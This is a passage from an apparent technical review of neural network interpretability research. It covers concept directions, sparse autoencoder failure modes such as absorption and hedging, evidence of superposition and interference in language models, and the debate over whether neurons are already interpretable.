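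For language models the evidence is less direct. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's answer probabilities changed smoothly. This shows that the positions affect the output, but we would expect some smoothness anyway, because a network's output is a continuous function of its activations. A stronger sign of an ordered scale would be a path from cold to hot that makes "warm" the most likely answer along the way. Mackey and colleagues cite better evidence that the shape matters. In experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, moving along the curve changed the model's choices smoothly, while leaving it could destroy the text's fluency.

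### What a small angle means

Before interpreting a small angle between two concepts' directions, a researcher has to check that it persists when the texts contain all combinations of the two concepts equally often. If it disappears, it came from the measurement; otherwise, retraining small models can help separate the remaining explanations. The table lists the results to expect, judging from the small networks above.

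| Reason for the small angle | Another training run | A wider layer | Training text without the shared contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts occur together | The same concepts are close | The angle grows, unless weight decay keeps it small | The angle grows |
| Lack of room alone | Different concepts are close | The angle grows | No consistent change |
| The model calculates with the relation | The structure returns, perhaps with other angles | The structure remains | The structure remains |

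Two concepts' directions can be close because the concepts often occur together or because the layer has too few dimensions to keep them apart. Widening the layer, the most obvious test, does not distinguish these causes because they often act together. The shortage of dimensions forces some concepts to be close, and the correlations influence which ones. Retraining from a different random start distinguishes the causes better, since unrelated concepts that are close only because of the shortage should have different neighbors each time.

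Related content need not produce a small angle. On one of the circles in Mackey and colleagues' addition network, the numbers from 0 to 52 wrap around ten times, so consecutive numbers are 68 degrees apart. The network depends on this arrangement, yet judging by cosines alone, 7 would seem to have little to do with 8.

Most researchers cannot retrain a large language model, but they can remove the dimensions that the concepts share, as in the city experiment. For weekdays, they would remove the plane that contains the circle and ask the model which day comes two days after Monday. If removing the plane harms the model's answers to such questions much more than its ability to recognize that a text mentions a weekday, and removing another plane with equal variance harms those answers less, then the model uses the order of the days. If both get equally worse, the circle may only be where the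 model stores the words.

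## Directions found by sparse autoencoders when features are correlated

Unlike regression, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It computes a list of latent values z from the activation h, and a reconstruction ĥ from those values:

z = σ(Eh + e)  and  ĥ = Dz + b

The rows of E are the encoder vectors, the columns of D are the decoder vectors, and e and b are learned constants. σ is a function, such as a ReLU, that sets most latents to zero. In the original design, training minimizes the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a sparsity penalty proportional to the sum of the latents. Some newer designs drop the penalty. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each token, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch of tokens.

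A sparse autoencoder looks like the right tool for superposition because it has more latents than the layer has dimensions and is trained to keep few of them active. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that if activations are linear in sparse features, sparse coding can recover those features, though not their order. They also cite encouraging results from before language models, in which people spotted the odd word out in a group 57% of the time when the groups were based on ordinary word embeddings and 71% of the time when they were based on sparse versions.

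### When sparse coding finds the true directions

The compressed-sensing results described earlier assume that the decoder is given the feature directions. A sparse autoencoder has to find the directions as well as the values. Classical proofs that only one set of directions fits the data assume that each activation is an exact sum of a few feature vectors and that different sparse combinations never produce the same activation. They also assume that the data contain several examples of every possible combination of active features. Even when these assumptions hold, training has to find the sparsest solution, and no efficient method does so in general.

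Correlated features violate the assumption about combinations. Suppose "animal" adds a₁ to the activation and "bird" adds a₂, and every text about birds is also about animals. The texts then produce only the activations 0, a₁ and a₁ + a₂. A dictionary with the vectors a₁ and a₂ reconstructs all three exactly, and so does one with a₁ and a₁ + a₂. The second dictionary needs only one active latent for a bird text, while the first needs two, so a method that penalizes the number of active latents will produce the second.

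The second dictionary cannot exactly fit a text with "bird" but not "animal", because latents cannot be negative. But if such texts are rare, a dictionary that gets them slightly wrong can still have the lower average loss.

Sparse autoencoders can also fail when features are independent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, stored 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so recovery was possible. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them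 among the most common features.

On a separate benchmark with correlated features, the average cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest latent was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK autoencoders and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other designs.

### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the bird-and-animal problem with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An autoencoder with four latents learned all four directions perfectly when the features were independent. The researchers then made one rare feature, the child, appear only with the common one, the parent. The parent's latent stopped responding whenever the child was present, and the child's latent added both vectors, which the paper calls absorption.

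The table shows the two solutions, with a₁ for the parent and a₂ for the child.

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Value with the parent alone | Value with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, no absorption | a₁ | a₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Child, no absorption | a₂ | a₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Parent, full absorption | a₁ − a₂ | a₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Child, full absorption | a₂ | a₁ + a₂ | 0 | 1 |

Both solutions rebuild every activation exactly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. The parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. The average sum of the two latents is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. For partial absorption, where the child's decoder vector is a₂ + δa₁, the sum is 0.30 − 0.05δ, so every increase in δ lowers the penalty. Fixing all decoder vectors at length 1 weakens the incentive for absorption but does not remove it,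 because the child's latent then needs a value of 1.41 to add both vectors, which makes the sum 0.27 with full absorption.

Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy. When the child appeared without the parent in 5% of its appearances, the activation of the parent's latent still fell from 1 to 0.67 on inputs with both. Absorption also occurs in TopK designs, which have no sparsity penalty, because limiting the number of active latents also favors using one latent instead of two.

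In Gemma-2-2B, one latent responds to most tokens that start with S but not to "short", which a second latent responds to. The second latent's decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but the second latent is about five times as active. Removing it strongly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of the decoder vector, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent had taken over the spelling information.

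Researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues describe a later benchmark of more than 200 autoencoders with similar results. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction in all seven designs but worsened absorption in six.

### Hedging

When a sparse autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, a single latent can mix correlated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave an autoencoder one latent for two orthogonal features. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs. Feature 2 was active on 20% of the inputs with feature 1 and never without it. The latent learned a mixture with about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, instead of representing only one of them.

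This mixture lowers the squared error. If the latent uses a₁ alone, it misses a₂ on 5% of inputs, giving an average error of 0.05. If it adds a₁ + 0.2a₂ whenever feature 1 is present, the error is 0.04 on the 20% of inputs with feature 1 alone and 0.64 on the 5% with both, an average of 0.04 over all inputs. If the encoder also reads some of feature 2, the average falls to 0.038, and the best mixture has 0.24 times as much of a₂ as of a₁, close to the experimental result. A stronger sparsity penalty does not remove the mixture, because feature 2 never activates the latent on an input where feature 1 would not.

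Hedging affects the encoder and decoder alike because the latent doesn't have to be distinguished from another one. For a single latent with decoder vector d, the value that minimizes the error is proportional to ⟨d, h⟩, so the best encoder vector points along d. Absorption involves two latents with overlapping decoder vectors. The parent latent must be 0 when both features are present, so its encoder vector has to lean away from the child, much as the probe for "cat" leaned away from "happy". Its decoder vector stays at a₁.

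If the latent is active exactly when feature 1 is present, the best constant b is the mean activation on inputs without feature 1, and the best decoder vector is the mean activation on inputs with feature 1 minus b. This is the concept vector of the previous section, and it has the same distortion. Its component along a₂ is P(f₂ given f₁) minus P(f₂ given not f₁).

| Relation between the features | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | Predicted a₂ component | Result of training |
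|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Feature 2 only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive, about a quarter |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive, but none with a strong penalty |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

When the features are anti-correlated, the constant b supplies an average amount of a₂. This is too much when feature 1 is present, so the latent subtracts some. A sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because a negative component never makes the latent more active. Someone reading the decoder vector might conclude that the model stores the two features as partial opposites, although their vectors are orthogonal. With two latents, the autoencoder learned both features correctly, whether they were correlated or anti-correlated.

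### Hedging in language models, and a compromise

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continuing training. If an old latent contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones, minus how far they moved along random directions. This difference was much larger for autoencoders with up to 4,096 latents than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested.

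The comparison with random directions is lenient because trained latents concentrate in directions where activations vary most. Further training probably moves old latents in those directions too, so some of the measured movement may not be hedging. In a more convincing example, a new latent for style sheets in web pages appeared, and the old latent that lost the largest component along it was for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets.

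Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring small groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, as well as all latents together. A parent's latent in a small group then cannot depend on a child's latent outside it. But each small group hedges, because it acts as a narrow autoencoder. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave the small groups less weight in the loss, so that absorption and hedging partly cancel. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect directions.

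A version of the Matryoshka autoencoder tested on Gemma-2-2B had five nested groups, each given 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. It did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a concept. It also did better on a test of targeted edits, but this is weaker evidence because a 2026 audit described by Shi and colleagues recommends against that test. A single multiplier cannot balance every pair of parent and child features, so some absorption and hedging remain.

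### Directions that change between training runs

Absorption and hedging should produce similar errors in every training run, but some other latents depend on the random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one of that run's decoder vectors. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Training on up to 10 billion tokens still left about 8% of latents unstable.

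The unstable latents were active less often, and removing them hardly affected reconstruction. Their explanations mentioned word fragments more often. Although the individual latents did not reappear across runs, together they covered much the same subspace each time. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. These reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. Crowding features into a few dimensions can therefore cause instability, though instability in real models may have other causes too.

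Stability helps expose latents that reflect no learned structure. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2, few latents were stable, yet automatically written explanations of the latents could score well. But a stable latent may still mix features, because absorption that lowers the loss in one run also lowers it in others. The matching rule would also pair a latent from a run with full absorption with one from a run without it, because a₂ and a₁ + a₂ have a cosine of 0.71, just above the threshold.

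Several methods try to make separate training runs learn similar directions. Archetypal autoencoders do this by tying their directions to points in the data, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows that the runs that appeared to agree had started from identical dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) solves for each activation's latent values separately before every update of the directions. This method recovered artificial dictionaries almost perfectly and gave more consistent results for vision and language models. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled directions from several runs and initialized a new autoencoder with those that recurred most often, which lost little explained variance.

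### How well nearly random directions score

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores require learned directions. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with the encoder or decoder vectors fixed at random values, or with each decoder vector kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting vector. The table gives their BatchTopK results for layer 12. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as a city's country, without altering others.

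| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explanations of the latents scored 0.88 when the decoder was kept near its initial values and 0.90 with full training. In the main comparison, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for the fully trained one. Those two restricted scores are the best from different versions, and no single version matched the fully trained autoencoder on every measure.

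The decoder kept near its random start can also still move substantially toward a feature. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at a right angle to that direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random vector would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 with the feature. The fully fixed decoder is therefore the cleaner test, and its editing score was clearly lower. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues cite, on the circuit a model uses to identify the recipient in a sentence, a fixed random decoder also did markedly worse than trained ones.

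Probing and explanation scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. An autoencoder with a random decoder can therefore score well, so high scores are almost no evidence that the decoder vectors match the model's features. At the other two sites tested, in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, editing scores were close to 0.5 for both trained and random versions, so the editing test is not very informative there.

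### Useful latents with the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluations of sparse autoencoders but do not reject the method. A latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly. Someone steering a model may want to add a "bird" vector that also contains "animal", and a hedged latent can detect its concept well in texts with the usual correlations. Shi and colleagues conclude that latents are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings. In the large benchmark, latents scored higher than individual neurons and principal components on probing and explanation.

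Shi and colleagues describe tests with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted data. In every setting, ordinary logistic regression beat probes built on sparse autoencoder latents on average. The main advantage of latents is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to label. Absorption is a serious weakness for monitoring, because a latent that seems to track deception could fail to activate on cases that have a more specific latent of their own.

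### Maps drawn from decoder vectors

Suppose a model stores "animal", "bird" and "fish" along the directions a₁, a₂ and a₃, which are at right angles. "Bird" and "fish" always appear with "animal" but never with each other. With full absorption, the decoder vectors are a₁, a₁ + a₂ and a₁ + a₃, and the encoder vectors are a₁ − a₂ − a₃, a₂ and a₃.

| Pair | Cosine in the model | Cosine of decoder vectors | Cosine of encoder vectors |
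|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and bird | 0 | 0.71 | −0.58 |
| Bird and fish | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sparsity preference would produce a neat cluster of animals in a similarity map of the decoder vectors. The decoder vectors would also pass the hierarchy test of Park and colleagues, because the difference between the "bird" and "animal" vectors is a₂, which is orthogonal to a₁. The model's own vectors would fail this test, because the cosine between their difference and the "animal" vector is −0.71.

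Every text about birds is also about animals, so the hierarchy is real. But we cannot tell from the activations whether "bird" adds a₂ to the "animal" direction a₁ or replaces it with a₁ + a₂, because the result is the same. The angle between the parent and child directions is therefore partly a convention, unless the parent's strength varies independently of the child's or some texts contain the child alone.

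Hedging can also produce clusters. Suppose a narrow autoencoder has latents for "algebra" and "geometry" but none for 25 other mathematical features. If each latent's decoder vector includes 0.2 times every missing feature's vector, the two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if all the features are orthogonal. Repeating the analysis with a wider autoencoder is not a sufficient check, because hedging declines but absorption can still keep related latents close.

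Comparing encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors is more informative. A parent and child latent with a positive decoder cosine and a negative encoder cosine fit the pattern of absorption, and Chanin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this asymmetry might help recover hierarchies. Encoder and decoder vectors can differ for other reasons, so a researcher still needs to check whether the parent latent goes inactive on the child's texts. For latents that change between runs, the position of a single decoder vector has little meaning, so researchers can compare only the subspace that the group spans.

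## Evidence of interference in trained language models

Researchers know every feature in advance in the small networks they build to study superposition, but they have no such list for a language model. This makes it hard to show that a layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions, and harder still to show that the overlaps between features do any damage.

Gemma-2B's embedding layer is one clear case of direct evidence for superposition. It replaces each of 256,000 tokens with a vector of 2,048 numbers. If no two tokens have the same vector, a decoder can always recover the token by finding the closest match. Each token then has its own recoverable feature, such as "the token is 'cat'", which makes 125 features per dimension. This superposition is mild because only one of these features is active at a time, so interference never adds up. It is still an open question whether later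 layers also represent more features than they have dimensions when those features are active together.

Direct evidence of superposition in a later layer would be a list of more features than the layer has dimensions, along with a decoder that recovers all of them. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) say the existing evidence is indirect and consists mainly of the success of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with 65,000 latents doesn't show that there are 65,000 features, because the researcher chooses the number of latents and some latents mix several features. Other studies look for consequences of superposition, such as errors when a model combines overlapping concepts, but this evidence is also indirect because those consequences can have other causes.

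### Predicting errors from angles

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested whether models fail more often when they have to combine concepts with similar directions. An ideal decoder could separate even very similar directions, so the prediction of more failures assumes that the model decodes imperfectly. If a probe vector is slightly wrong, the resulting error is at most the size of the mistake times the length of the activation. Two active features with orthogonal vectors of length 1 give an activation of length 1.41, and two with a cosine of 0.9 give one of length 1.95, so the maximum error from the same mistake is 38% larger.

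For each direction involved in the task, their score, compositional interference, adds up the absolute cosines between that direction and the others, then divides by the number of directions. The highest result is the score. With two concepts, this ranks pairs by absolute cosine, so opposite directions score as high as identical ones, although by the argument about lengths opposite directions would reduce the damage.

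The first experiments used SCAN, an artificial task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. They estimated each word's direction by averaging the activations at that word. Commands with higher scores failed more often, and this mostly held among commands of the same length.

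The relationship was weak for individual commands. The strongest correlation between score and correctness was −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variance. Most of the other correlations were between −0.04 and −0.22, and a few were slightly positive in networks that made almost no errors. Each result comes from a single training run.

SCAN also provides little evidence about a shortage of dimensions. Its commands use only 13 different words, so a network with 32 or 64 dimensions has room to give each word its own axis. The directions still overlapped when the network had been trained on few commands, and became closer to orthogonal when it had been trained on more. The correlations were no stronger in the networks with eight dimensions, where the directions for 13 words must overlap. The networks had probably not yet learned to separate some words, which would explain both the small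 angles and the errors.

The tests on Llama-3.2-3B are closer to ordinary use. One set had two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues kept only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately. They took the activation at the last token of each part and subtracted the average activation for similar prompts, because the angles between raw activations mostly reflected the type of prompt. The other set tested whether the model could recall a fact in another language. They compared the activation for the English version with the main directions in which activations varied across 8,000 texts in that language.

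Accuracy fell as the score rose in both sets. Lu and colleagues sorted the two-step questions into bins by score and found a correlation of −0.855 between score and accuracy. In the multilingual test, the score predicted errors better than a baseline in every language.

The correlation of −0.855 overstates the relationship for individual questions, because averaging within bins removes most of the variation between them. A correlation of −0.1 for individual questions would become about −0.87 in bins of 300. The result shows a regular trend, but not that the score can identify which questions a model will get wrong.

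The cause of the trend is also uncertain. The activation for a whole query contains everything the model represents about it, so a small angle between two queries may not come from overlapping features. A model might also represent obscure facts less distinctly and fail on them for some other reason. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the overlap itself and test whether accuracy changes. The multilingual score is also harder to interpret because it sums cosines over many directions. A fact with a cosine of 0.6 to one of a language's directions gets a score of 0.6, while a fact with a cosine of 0.1 to each of 36 directions gets 3.6, even though both make the same angle with the language's subspace.

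Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores helpful interference, such as the contribution of "December" to the readout of "Christmas". Still, the score ranked questions by difficulty before the model had seen any of the combined questions, so the angles contain information about the model's behavior.

### Whether models correct interference

A model that computes with overlapping features in layer after layer has to remove the interference along the way, or errors accumulate. Hänni and colleagues predict from theory that such a model responds less to random disturbances than to disturbances along a feature's direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested six language models for this effect, which they call feature-specific error correction.

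The researchers rotated an activation in an early layer toward a chosen direction, kept its length the same, and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations have little effect. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold, taking the median over 30 short texts. They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the components of the disturbance along the two directions. The researchers modeled the effect as an increasing function of

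w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ

where w₁ and w₂ allow for different sensitivities. Suppose each direction alone crosses the threshold at size 1. An equal mixture then crosses it at size 2^(1/2 − 1/p). With p = 2 this is 1, so the mixture works as well as either direction alone. With a larger p, the mixture has to be bigger, up to 1.41 when only the largest component matters.

An exponent of 2 cannot single out more directions than there are dimensions, because the sum of squared readouts over any number of features is a quadratic function of d coordinates, with at most d nonzero eigenvalues. In the triangle, for instance, the squared readouts of any unit vector sum to 1.5, so the three feature directions do not stand out from any others.

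The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The concept vectors cover properties such as gender, wealth and language. The MELBO method searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra size needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Frequently active autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
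| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

The differences between randomly paired texts are the best control. The researchers built them the same way as the concept vectors, but without a shared concept in each pair, so ordinary variation among activations can't explain the higher exponent. The exponent for concept vectors also stayed above 2 in the other five models and fell steadily toward 2 as the researchers rotated the vectors toward random directions.

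This is good evidence that the models respond differently to some concept directions than to mixtures of them. The effect is only a few percent, although errors in estimating the directions would make it look smaller than it is. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent fell in the same way when the tested directions were slightly inaccurate.

This result is weaker evidence of superposition. The main test used 33 concept vectors in Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584 dimensions. A model with 33 orthogonal features and a separate threshold for each would also give an exponent above 2. The test therefore rules out one way of treating all directions alike, but it doesn't show how many features the model has. The test also left out pairs of vectors with a cosine of 0.1 or more, where interference should be largest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention another possible explanation,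 that models push unusual activations back toward a curved surface on which normal activations lie. Their preliminary attempts to find features by searching for high exponents found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Overlaps that are not random

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for pairs of latents that seem unrelated to a human reader but interfere with each other. They found patterns of interference that two small language models had in common, and interventions based on these patterns had predictable effects on much larger models from other families. Calculations of typical interference don't account for such patterns, because they usually assume random directions, so that the contributions of different features mostly cancel.

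Chance alone would not make separately trained models share the same odd overlaps. The overlaps may come from the training text, which is similar for most language models and contains many associations that people would not think of. Some could also come from the autoencoders, which can merge correlated features in similar ways in both models. However, that would not easily explain the effects on the larger models. For feature pairs with these shared overlaps, treating interference as random noise would underestimate it on texts that repeatedly bring the two features together. Two concepts can also be close in every model without a relation that people would recognize.

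Borobia and colleagues measured how much trained directions differ from random ones. For each set of directions, they calculated the smallest mean squared interference that any linear readout could achieve and divided it by the theoretical minimum for a set of that size. Random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a score close to 1 doesn't show that training found an efficient arrangement.

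A score of 1 doesn't show that the features can be read. Four features in a plane, two along each axis, score 1, although no decoder can tell apart the two on the same axis. The score rises when some features are more crowded than others. In the triangle, the squared interference over all pairs, counted in both directions, adds up to 1.5, which is the minimum. If two of the three features share one axis and the third lies along the other, the total is 2 and the score is 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

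The 40 trained sets were 24 autoencoder decoders and 16 sets of output vectors from a model's own neurons. All of them scored higher than random sets, with scores between 1.0055 and 1.2018. To check whether autoencoder training alone produces such scores, Borobia and colleagues compared autoencoders for the small model SmolLM2-135M with autoencoders for a copy of it with random weights. The autoencoders for the random copy scored between 1.0038 and 1.0065, lower than those for the trained model in all ten layers.

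The crowding therefore depends on what the model learned, at least in this one pair of models. The decoder vectors may still exaggerate the crowding in the model's activations, since absorption can make them overlap even when the model's own directions are orthogonal. The output vectors of neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model.

Because the score uses squares, even the highest score means that interference is typically only about 10% larger than for random directions. The most crowded features have much worse interference. Every trained set needed 4 to 40 fewer active features than a random set of the same size before some feature was certain to be unreadable by any linear rule. Random directions therefore model average interference reasonably well but underestimate the worst interference.

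### The case for clean neurons

Much of the original case for superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread this evidence. In the best-known example, from the early image classifier InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

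Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1 with changes that later became standard for deep networks. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new versions, across networks that differed in size by a factor of 300. Smaller networks learned broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things in one neuron. If this holds more widely, a shortage of neurons makes a network's concepts less detailed but doesn't make unrelated concepts share neurons.

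Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its value. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures are preliminary and depend on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it.

They also depend on what counts as related. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata followed this neuron during training and has good reason to call this one job. Without that history, a reviewer looking for connections could find one between many pairs of topics. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes two objections from an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research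 Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Other work supports parts of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder latents do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

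*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) examines both what makes a neuron respond and what the neuron adds to the activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to an unrelated question about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, which is correct for John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Many neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs may therefore have a single effect.

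### How many features clean neurons allow

Cammarata counts a neuron's jobs separately for each pole (its positive and negative values), so an audit that finds one job per pole doesn't rule out the simplest form of superposition. A neuron that has one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative holds two features in one dimension, as in the example h = z₁ − z₂, where a ReLU is needed to tell them apart. If each neuron had only one job across both poles, the layer would hold one feature per dimension and there would be no superposition.

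We also can't infer from clean neurons how many features the activation holds. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's value, to the activation that passes from layer to layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, but the activation has only 4,096 dimensions. That makes 3.5 output vectors per dimension from one layer and 112 from the whole model. Clean neurons would therefore put the activation in heavy superposition if each one added a different feature and later layers could recover those features.

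Many neurons may instead add the same few thousand concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, so neurons in different layers could well contribute to the same concept. Researchers can't tell from the share of clean neurons how many distinct concepts neurons add, so they would have to count those concepts to settle the question.

The number of neurons that matter on each token is another clue. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer of one model, and its prediction loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons required fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number required rose about twentyfold.

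The largest Gemma 3 model has 21,504 neurons per layer, so 21.5% is about 4,600 neurons, and its activation has 5,376 dimensions. If each of those 4,600 neurons represented a separate feature, there would be almost as many active features as dimensions. Sparse decoding could not recover them, because it needs several times more dimensions than active features. More probably, many of these neurons make small contributions to the same features, in which case even a neuron with a single function is not the same thing as a feature.

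Some features may also exist only in combinations of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that selected neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The activations thus contain information about harmful text that the selected neurons do not capture.

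### Orthogonal concepts in vision models

Lu and colleagues found that language models fail more often when directions are close. This fits a theorem by Uselis and colleagues that, under strict conditions, perfect generalization to new combinations requires orthogonal concepts. Uselis and colleagues also checked how well existing image models match the theory. A sum of one vector per concept value explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models that matched the sum better were more accurate on combinations absent from the probes' training data.

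These results don't show how models behave when concepts outnumber dimensions. One of the main datasets, dSprites, varies only six concepts, such as shape, size and color, and the models have hundreds of dimensions, so they can easily keep the six concepts orthogonal. A model with more concepts than dimensions could not both generalize perfectly and meet the theorem's strict conditions.

Vision models can also have several directions for what people would call one concept. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied 46 image models. They estimated, for example, the direction from "two" to "three" separately for dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. The table shows how often a direction was consistent beyond chance, within one kind of image and between kinds.

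| Change | Within one kind of image | Between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 47% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 52% |
| Dry to wet | 98% | 18% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 82% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77% |

In one model trained on labeled images, the direction from two to three fingers had an average cosine of 0.59 with other changes from two to three fingers, but at most 0.04 with the same change in dots, digits or spheres. In a SigLIP model, trained on captioned images, the corresponding cosines were 0.86 and at most 0.30. A single cosine between "three" and another concept would therefore depend on which images the researcher used. A layer that represents "three" separately for each kind of image also needs several directions for what a person would list as one concept.

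## What a claim about concept structure has to show

The claim that language models represent birds as a kind of animal is too vague to test. If a probe fails, a defender can try another layer, other texts or another definition of "animal". Lee and colleagues make the same complaint about the hypothesis that some features have their own direction (the weak linear representation hypothesis). Its supporters can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the feature isn't one of the "some".

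Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a feature is linearly represented should specify the model, the location in it, the feature and the distribution of inputs. Specifying the feature means giving its possible values, a rule that labels each input, a loss that scores wrong readouts and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at that location if some linear map of the activation, plus a constant, has an average loss of at most ε over that distribution.

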